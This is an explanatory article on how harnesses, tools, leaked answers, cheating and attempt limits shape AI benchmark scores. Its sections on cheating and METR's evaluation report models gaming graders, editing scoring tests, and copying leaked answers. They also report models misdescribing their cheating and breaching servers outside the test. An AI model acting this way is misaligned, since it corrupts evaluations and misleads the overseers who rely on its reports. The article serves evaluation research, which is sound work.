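| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's | Max |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | High |

Only the increase from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9, isolates the effect of the harness. The increase from 7.8% to 38.3% is larger, a factor of 4.9, but those two scores come from different task sets as well as different harnesses.

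The comparison with Opus 5 has the same fault, and the effort levels differ too. There is no reliable way to correct for the difference in task sets. The launch paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder. Sol's official scores fit the launch paper. OpenAI's settings raised Sol's public score by 25 points. The same gain in points on the semi-private games would have put Sol at about 33%, ahead of Opus 5, but the same proportional gain would have put it at about 22%, behind Opus 5.

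With the same harness and task set, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and OpenAI's model scored 7.8%. Even that comparison may have been unfair to OpenAI. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups. The *Standard harness*, as ARC Prize now calls it, is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that carries the model's visible notes over from turn to turn. The *Provider Adapter* uses the context features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserved the hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the semi-private set.

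| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

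The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores from each column, so they come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses run at "max" effort and 80 points when both run at "low". The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every level, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved at the same effort.

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so some of the difference may be chance. The model may also put more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, when it can't reason privately. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it would fit OpenAI's account of what went wrong with Sol.

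Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. But the title overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had also given GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction, and it reached only 38.3% on the public set. The task sets differ, but the same kind of harness evidently doesn't bring every model to 99.9%.

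Constantin traces another misleading comparison. Many reports, including one in Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Both scores come from the semi-private set this time, but Astra had the Provider Adapter and Sol had the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement was still enormous, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### The case for each harness

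ARC Prize argues that using the same minimal interface for every company's models allows a fair comparison. The Standard harness provides everything needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. Writing useful notes is a skill, and a harness that stores everything for the model would test that skill less. Astra, for example, developed a compact notation for its plans, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

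The results on the community leaderboard support ARC Prize's concern about human ingenuity. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has already happened, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public set with Schema, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's harness. The researchers reran the weaker games at higher effort and kept the better scores, but that can hardly explain the 82-point gap. People supplied the method that the model followed in Schema. If ARC Prize admitted such harnesses to the official leaderboard, a company could raise its ranking by hiring better harness designers.

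OpenAI argues that neither of its settings gives the model any information about the games. It trains its models to reason privately, keeps that reasoning in the conversation and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and users of those products don't face. OpenAI added that at least one earlier surprisingly low score on a public benchmark had also involved a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

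ARC Prize's policy strengthens this argument. The organization aims to test people and AI systems by the same procedure, and the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize can answer that the model was free to write its thoughts down. But a model trained to have its earlier reasoning available may have had little practice copying the important parts into its replies, and the July harness eventually dropped even those notes from the record.

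OpenAI has the better argument about what a model can do. Astra scored 99.9% with general-purpose settings, so 62.7% is not the limit of its ability at these games. The Standard score remains useful for the narrower comparison of how well different models play when they have to keep their own notes.

### Labelled scores and the limits of "general"

In July, Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, while allowing general API settings that are available to any customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. In September, in the same post as Astra's scores, ARC Prize announced that it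 would report Standard harness and Provider Adapter results separately and label each result.

By December, according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with the Standard harness at 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. With provider adapters, Astra had 100% and Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which must be its adapter score. Fable 5.2 is therefore ahead of Astra with the Standard harness but behind it with adapters, and a single table without harness labels would have hidden that. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the three models.

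A harness label helps only if it is reported with the score. The *Results* list has one ARC-AGI-3 column, which includes both GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78%. Anyone who copies the two figures into an article without naming the harnesses will repeat the mistake that Constantin described. The Standard harness isn't perfectly constant either, since ARC Prize changed its prompt in June. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models, because retesting would have cost an estimated $40,000.

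"Provider Adapter" also covers a different set of features for each company. A lead of two or three points in that column could come from a better model or from better compaction. This doesn't matter much to a customer who will use both together, but a researcher comparing the models can't tell which one produced the lead.

Deciding which features count as general is harder. The day after the benchmark's release, people were arguing about a harness from the company Symbolica, in which one copy of the model directs others and receives short summaries from them. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, on the forum Hacker News, lairv passed on the developers' claim that the harness wasn't specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Both claims could be partly right, since dividing work between copies of a model can be useful for almost any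 task, while the prompts that direct them may be full of advice about grid games.

Strands Agents is a toolkit for building AI agents. Its developers reported scoring 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Opus 5, presumably on the public games, using software they describe as their production toolkit. It keeps the history in a log file and lets the model look up the parts it needs. This method isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3. But the Provider Adapter is reserved for features designed by the model's own provider, so an outside developer's memory system doesn't qualify, however general it is.

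The official boundary therefore depends partly on who wrote the software and where it runs. The launch paper noted that prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1, and predicted that the best harness ideas would follow the same path. It also said that models might already be using tools on the company's own servers, where ARC Prize couldn't see them. So a feature that counts as a custom harness this year could count as part of the "model" next year, even if its function hasn't changed.

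Evaluators could check more directly whether a harness is general by running it, unchanged, on unrelated tasks. ARC Prize complained that custom harnesses raise the score on ARC-AGI-3 without improving performance in any other domain, and this experiment would test that claim. Retained reasoning and compaction would probably pass, because OpenAI already relies on them for programming and ordinary conversation. Schema might help with other games but not with legal research. Evaluators would still have to decide, preferably before seeing the results, how many kinds of task a harness must improve to count as general.

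## Tools, outside information and forbidden shortcuts

A harness also controls which tools a model can use, and a tool can change what a task measures. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the first thousand prime numbers. A correct answer is evidence of careful calculation if the model had no tools and had to list and add the primes itself, but of simple programming if it could write a few lines of Python and run them in a code interpreter.

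A question about a patient's symptoms tests medical knowledge and reasoning when the model works alone. With a search engine, the question also tests whether the model can find a reliable page and apply it to the patient, which is closer to what a doctor with a computer does. But if the model finds a page that contains the exam question and its answer, it only has to copy the answer.

File access lets a model keep notes, but it can also expose information the evaluators didn't mean to provide. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found that systems had discovered the solution to a security exercise in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally left it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, some systems read later changes to the code in the project's version history.

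### Scores with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on it with and without tools for its *System Card* (2026). According to a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The difference is 7.9 points, or roughly 200 questions.

"With tools" meant web search, opening web pages and running code. It also meant compacting the conversation every 50,000 tokens, up to three million in total. The extra 200 questions could therefore reflect facts from the web, more accurate calculation or more room to work. A third run with code but no web access would have helped separate these explanations.

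Tools don't help every model equally, so there is no standard number of points to subtract from a score with tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that xAI's Grok 4 went from 25.4% to 38.6% on the same benchmark when it could search the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores with tools of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos Preview scored 56.8%, almost the same as Astra, but without tools. Even two scores labeled "with tools" may not be comparable, because one company's tools can include things that another's do not.

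ARC Prize avoids some of this confusion by setting a default. When it tests leading companies' models, it turns on no additional tools, not even code execution, and the published configuration file for each model must state any exception. If the file lists no tools, readers therefore know that ARC Prize didn't supply any, although the company may still have run some on its own servers. Without this default, a missing entry could also mean that tools were supplied but not listed.

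ARC Prize rules out web search for a separate reason. A model may leak part of a semi-private task by pasting it into a search query. The rules are looser for outside developers who ask ARC Prize to verify their own systems. These systems may use the internet and call external services that are commercially available to everyone, but ARC Prize rarely verifies systems that send data to services it doesn't trust.

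### When a system finds the answers online

A system with web access can find a benchmark's questions and answers while taking the test. Wang and colleagues call this *search-time contamination*. It can affect even a benchmark published after the model's training ended.

Wang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of leakage. In *benchmark metadata leakage*, the search results point to pages about the benchmark, such as the site that hosts its data, but the system hasn't opened them. In *question-context leakage*, the system opens a page with the wording of the question or the passage behind it, but without the answer. In *explicit answer leakage*, the page contains both the question and the answer. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba system that repeatedly searches, reads and reasons, on six sets of medical questions. In one run, the system found the answer on the homework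 site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and submitted that answer.

The table gives the system's scores with web access off and on, and the share of questions where the researchers' detector found an explicit answer leak.

| Question set | Web off | Web on | Answer leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical part | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
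| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Leaked answers clearly helped the system on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its tentative answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted steps with no tentative answer as wrong.

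But leaks explain only part of what the system gained from the web. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it got 23 right without the web and 37 with it. The detector found leaked answers for three questions, so those leaks account for at most three of the 14 it gained. On MedMCQA, the system scored 72.5% on the whole set without the web, and with the web it answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly. If it would otherwise have got 72.5% of the leaked questions right, the leaks added about 5 of the 15 points it gained. The detector also misses some leaks, and on Medbullets it caught 83% of those that people had identified.

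Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the system's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the questions with no leak of any kind (20.8%). The comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the system scored higher on the questions without leaks (90.2%) than on the whole set. Hard questions may lead to longer searches, which have more chances to turn up a page about the benchmark.

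A high rate of leakage doesn't always mean a large effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so search can have added only two points. (MedQA is an old public benchmark, and the 97% may itself owe something to training on its questions.)

### Blocked sites and audited logs

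The usual remedy is to block sites that host benchmark data. CAISI's *Background* reports that after the testing company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, performance on the questions with leaked answers fell by about 15%. Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, both in search results and when the model tried to open them directly.

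A blocklist covers only the known copies of a benchmark's questions. Wang and colleagues point out that medical exam questions also circulate on forums, in question banks and on teaching sites. Counting visits to blocked addresses is also a poor measure of contamination, because a dataset's page may show the questions without the answers.

Evaluators can instead list the sites a system may visit and block everything else. How well this prevents leaks depends on the questions. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search a restricted collection of sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues would like every system to search the same isolated collection of documents, which would also make comparisons fairer. Someone would still have to check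 that collection for answers, and a system's score there might not predict its performance on the open web.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes setting internet access separately for each kind of test. In CAISI's logs, systems used the internet most often to install software packages, which doesn't involve looking up answers. CAISI now runs its programming tests entirely offline. In its cybersecurity tests, systems can install packages and visit approved sites, because they also had legitimate reasons to read documentation.

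The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has deliberately allowed full internet access in cybersecurity tests, because a human attacker would have it. This access created a security problem, as AISI's monitoring later detected data leaving one of the testing systems. Evaluators also can't assume that a system will stay within its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's servers while looking for a benchmark's solutions.

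Evaluators can also check a system's browsing after the test. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, review every transcript from Humanity's Last Exam for answers taken from the web, and marked the confirmed cases as wrong. Such an audit needs complete records, but commercial research systems usually give customers only a summary and a list of web addresses, not the search queries or the text the system read. Wang and colleagues had to check Gemini by comparing each question with the pages it had visited and then inspecting the matches by hand. Even with a complete log, evaluators may not be able to tell whether a system used the answer on a page or had already worked it out.

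### What counts as cheating

*Cheating* on a benchmark means succeeding by a method the rules forbid. Reading a published solution can be cheating or ordinary research, depending on the rules, so they must state before the run whether it is allowed.

Suppose systems A and B each fix 50 of 100 bugs. A made 10 of its fixes after reading a newer version of the code in which someone had already corrected the bug, and B made 15 of its fixes after reading the software's documentation online. If the rules forbid published fixes, B wins by 50 to 40. If they forbid all internet use, A wins by 40 to 35. If they allow anything public, the systems tie at 50. All three rules are defensible, so evaluators who choose one after seeing the logs are also deciding the result.

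CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, unaware that other evaluators ran it without access. It learned of the difference by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which setting to use.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post from late 2025, define cheating more broadly, as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it actually works, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They describe two types. In *solution contamination*, the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, such as an online walkthrough of a security exercise. In *grader gaming*, the model satisfies the automatic marking without doing the intended task. For example, if the marking only checks whether a program passes certain tests, the model may switch off the part of the program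 that was reporting the error.

CAISI searched its old test logs for runs in which the model had looked up a solution or gamed the grader. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model had found a solution online. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by using newer versions of the code and another 0.2% by gaming the grader. The rate was much higher, at least 4.8%, on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where the model has to exploit a known security flaw to produce a certain effect on a server. Some models produced the effect by cruder means unrelated to the flaw.

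These rates are small compared with the harness effects on the same kind of benchmark, but they are averages over several models. All the grader gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini, on five of 498 tasks. It raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point, which could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests used to score their work, but the scoring software restored the originals before scoring. All 14 models in one analysis of Cybench tried at least once to guess a secret answer from the wording of the task, and none succeeded. These attempts don't meet the definition of cheating as success by an excluded route, but they suggest what a model might do if the scoring were weaker.

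### Reviewing the transcripts

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it used other AI models to check transcripts for cheating, because there were too many for people to read. Each reviewing model gets a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. CAISI also supplies the intended solution and tells the reviewer whether the run succeeded, because reviewers were bad at working this out from the transcript.

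CAISI began with model reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search. People then checked the flagged runs and narrowed the criteria. Several models review each transcript, which reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistakes. Disagreements between reviewers also helped CAISI find unclear rules while it was developing the criteria. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, but the model reviewers may have missed others.

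AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their private reasoning was not a reliable check either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

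All five models in AISI's analysis attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. That figure counts attempts, many of which may have failed, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's rates of successful cheating. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suggests that the details of their training matter more than capability. AISI's automatic monitor can miss cases, but for its published capability scores people also review the transcripts, and AISI knows of no cheating that both checks missed.

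### Three ways to score a cheated run

When reviewers find a cheated run, evaluators can count it as a failure, exclude it or count it as a success. This choice can affect the results more than the rate of cheating suggests, because cheating may be concentrated in the hardest tasks.

Suppose a system attempts ten short tasks and ten long ones, once each. On the short tasks, it succeeds honestly eight times, succeeds by cheating once and fails once. On the long tasks, it succeeds honestly once, succeeds by cheating six times and fails three times.

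| Cheated runs count as | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 8/10 = 80% | 1/10 = 10% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Nothing (excluded) | 8/9 = 89% | 1/4 = 25% | 9/13 = 69% |
| Successes | 9/10 = 90% | 7/10 = 70% | 16/20 = 80% |

Counting cheated runs as failures measures how often the system delivers a solution within the rules. This suits a customer who would reject solutions that break them. It probably understates what the system can do, because the system might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if the shortcut had been unavailable.

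Excluding the seven tasks where the system cheated biases the score. It removes six of the ten long tasks but only one short task, so the 69% comes mostly from easy work. If the short tasks as a group and the long tasks as a group are given equal weight, the result is 57%. Exclusion also rewards a system for getting caught, since this one would have scored 45% if it had failed the same seven tasks honestly.

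If cheated runs count as successes, the score measures how often the system satisfies the scoring software by any means. The 80% is therefore a poor guide to how the system would do on a new task with no shortcut. A safety evaluator may still want to record the cheating, since a system that gets into the scoring software has shown some skill at attacking software, but the task was meant to test a different ability.

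CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs if they are rare, and having an automatic judge mark them as failures if they are common. Discarding a few runs from a large test will seldom change the result much. When comparing models, however, treating cheated runs the same way for every model is safer, because cheating can be rare for one model and common for another.

If there is time, evaluators can close the shortcut and rerun the seven tasks, so they don't have to guess how the system would have done without it. If the system then solves three of them within the rules, its score becomes 12 out of 20, or 60%.

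### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the choice between these treatments changed METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, by a factor of more than 20. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure to express AI ability in human terms. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

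METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a skilled person, in most cases by paying experts to do it. The tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The AI system then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The curve can be written as

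p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the system would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long a system can work on its own. Systems usually finish the tasks they can do in a fraction of the time people need. A system with a two-hour horizon can't be assumed to do half of everything that takes a person two hours, since other kinds of work may give very different results. METR compares its tasks to what a new employee or freelancer, with little knowledge of the project, could do in the stated time. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, warned that many people overstate how precise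 the measurements are.

For these tasks, METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In some runs, Sol extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under all three treatments.

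| Cheated runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (excluded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks of eight-hour working days. Excluding the cheated runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect where the curve falls, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval. Counting those runs as successes pushed the estimate far beyond what the tasks could measure. METR had already warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, and it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

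The 11.3-hour estimate can be compared with those for earlier models because METR scores them by the same rule. It probably understates what Sol could do without cheating, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Undetected cheating would inflate the estimate. The interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't account for either possibility, because it takes the treatment of the cheated runs as given. These results don't support the claim that Sol can do 270-hour tasks, or that it is better or worse than a model with a horizon of, say, 15 hours.

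METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. The conclusion is plausible, but the time horizon was only weak evidence for it. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

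The same problem could distort comparisons with later models. In an OpenAI test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in the product, did so in 48.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If Astra also cheats less on METR's tasks, it will lose fewer runs to disqualification. Its time horizon could then be longer than Sol's even if it were no better at the work.

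### Prohibitions that nobody stated

METR believes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. That raises the question of whether evaluators can fairly penalise a system for breaking a rule they never gave it.

CAISI considers a measurement invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This is right as far as measurement goes, because a system that copies a published fix hasn't shown that it can fix a new bug, even if nobody told it not to copy. CAISI adds that counting such successes disadvantages models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

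It doesn't follow that the system deserves a zero, or that a report should accuse it of breaking the rules. When asked about their actions, the models in AISI's tests often described them as allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood. CAISI also found faults in its own instructions. It hadn't told models not to look up solutions to the Cybench exercises, and on CVE-Bench it had forbidden them to look up any additional information about the vulnerability. Taken literally, the CVE-Bench instruction ruled out downloading the program's source code, although CAISI considered that reasonable. A model that followed the instruction would have been at a disadvantage against one that ignored it.

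CAISI rewrote the instructions to allow the source code but forbid ready-made attacks and detailed analyses of the flaw. The new instructions also state that producing the required effect without using the flaw will count as a failure. CAISI advises stating "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". The clearer wording also reduced the number of runs that reviewers wrongly flagged.

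No list of rules can cover everything, and some limits don't need stating. For example, no reasonable reading of a programming task permits an attack on another company's servers. Evaluators can cover such cases with a general rule, such as that the scoring software and all systems outside the task are off limits. They can then fairly count any violation as a failure.

Looking something up is different, because people do it in most jobs and the evaluators may well have meant to allow it. If the rules didn't address it, the fairest course is to void the affected runs, clarify the rules and rerun those tasks for every system in the comparison. Evaluators who can't rerun the tasks can publish two scores, one counting the affected runs as successes and the other counting them as failures, and say that the rules didn't cover looking things up.

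Some customers will want to know whether a system respects unstated limits. This needs a separate test, like OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its authorised target. If a programming benchmark tests for this too, a low score could mean either that the system can't program or that it misjudged what the evaluators would accept.

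## Limits on time, attempts, computing and money

Evaluators also have to decide how much time, computing and money a system may use on each task, and how many attempts it gets. A time limit stops the run after a set number of minutes or hours. An attempt limit fixes how many answers the system may submit, or how many runs count towards its score. Outsiders can rarely measure the computing a model uses, so a computing limit usually caps the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A money limit caps the bill, which is normally calculated from the provider's published prices.

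A system can stay within one limit and still use large amounts of other resources. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model in parallel for an hour, it stays within a one-hour limit but uses a thousand hours of computing time.

### Ways to spend a larger budget

The simplest way to use more computing is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Many providers sell this as an effort setting, and customers can reproduce a result by choosing the same setting if it is commercially available. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed a published score for its model Sol on the ExploitBench benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that isn't offered commercially for Sol.

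Evaluators can also run the model several times on the same task. Anyone can buy extra runs, but a user must then choose one of the answers. With *majority voting*, the user takes the most common answer. This needs no outside help, but it only works if the answers are easy to compare, like numbers or multiple-choice letters. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

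Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt has a 40% chance of being right. A user who makes five attempts and takes the majority answer will be right only 32% of the time, which is worse than making a single attempt. An evaluator who counts the question as solved if any of the five attempts is right will report a 92% success rate.

To get the 92% with this best-of-n approach, the user needs a *checker* that can pick out the right answer. The checker may be a set of software tests, a proof assistant, a second model or the benchmark's own marking software. A user with the same tests or proof assistant can reproduce the result. A second model is easy to buy, but it may pick a convincing wrong answer. Nobody has a benchmark's marking software for a new problem, so a score that depends on it shows what the model can produce, not what a user could find among its outputs.

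The rules for attempts need exact wording. In OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), each model had five tries to generate a fix for each bug in SWE-bench Verified, and a bug counted as a failure if all five tries failed. A failed try could mean that the model produced no usable code or that its code didn't pass the scoring tests. In the second case, the result would be a form of pass@5.

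### Estimating pass@k

Suppose evaluators run a system ten times on one task and it succeeds three times. Their estimate for a single attempt is 0.30. To estimate pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, they can imagine drawing five of the ten recorded runs at random. There are 252 ways to do this, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. In general, for *n* runs with *c* successes,

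pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The evaluators need at least *k* runs to use it.

This estimate is *unbiased*, which means that if the evaluators repeated the experiment many times, their estimates would average to the true chance. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.83 here and is too low on average. An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, which puts the true pass@5 between about 0.29 and more than 0.99.

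The matching estimate for the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where *c* is the number of successes in *n* runs. With three successes in ten runs, it is zero for *k* = 5, because no group of five runs can consist only of successes. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimated chance that all five attempts succeed is 126/252, or 0.50, while the pass@5 estimate is 1.

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This is usually true of fresh runs with identical settings. The assumption fails if the system keeps notes from earlier attempts or learns which of its answers were wrong. Evaluators then have to give the system *k* attempts in sequence, repeat this several times and count how often it succeeds.

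Even when the attempts are independent, evaluators can't calculate these measures from a benchmark's average score, because some tasks may be harder than others. A system that averages 90% will succeed in all ten attempts on about 35% of the tasks if they are equally hard for it, but on 90% of them if it always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Evaluators should therefore calculate the measure for each task and then average the results.

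### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four. Questions in a group differ in wording, names or layout but are meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty. Each model attempted every question six times, without tools.

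The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The strictest measure required a model to be right in all 16 runs on a group of four questions, with four runs per question, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. If a model gets one question wrong in just one of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is 5/15. This lowers the score for the whole group to 33%, even if the model never fails the other three questions.

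Small differences between models therefore grow on the 16-run measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the 16-run measure. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures. Without the refusals, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

The results also show how inaccurate the independence assumption can be when applied to an average score. Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If every question had been equally hard for it, it would have answered about 91.5% of them correctly on all four tries. The actual figure was 97.5%, and its pass@4 was 97.9%. Astra evidently solved nearly all of the questions every time and the rest almost never, so a user would gain very little by asking it again.

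Failures on related questions were closer to independent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of the questions correctly in all four runs. If failures within a group of four related questions were independent, the model would have got all 16 runs right in 77.4% of the groups (0.938⁴). It did so in 80.5%, so failing one question was only weak evidence that it would fail a similar one.

Longer reasoning made models more consistent. When Kelly and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to maximum effort, its score on the 16-run measure rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, although it could already solve at least one question in nearly every group. The benefit depended on the kind of question. Higher effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 on questions about what a picture shows.

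The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several older models had failed, so the 85.8% isn't the rate at which leading models handle everyday questions. The figure is irrelevant to someone who asks a question once, and matters more to a company that wants to run a simple automated step thousands of times without anyone checking.

### Fifty submissions or 10,000

At the International Olympiad in Informatics, school students write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) explains that each problem has several subtasks. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask.

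OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 contest. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem and had to pick 50 to submit. To choose them, the model wrote random test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the results of the available tests, then submitted the best program from the best group. OpenAI had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier years.

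The system scored 213 points under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem. If it had chosen those submissions at random, it would have averaged 156. With the limit raised to 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14. The International Olympiad in Informatics lists the 2024 medal lines as 216.97 for bronze, 289.31 for silver and 359.71 for gold, so the system finished about four points short of bronze under the official limit and just above the gold line under the higher one.

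The 362 points show that o1-ioi could write programs good enough for gold. But with 10,000 submissions, the olympiad's marking software identified which programs those were. OpenAI's selection method recovered only 57 points of the 206-point gap between choosing programs at random and trying them all.

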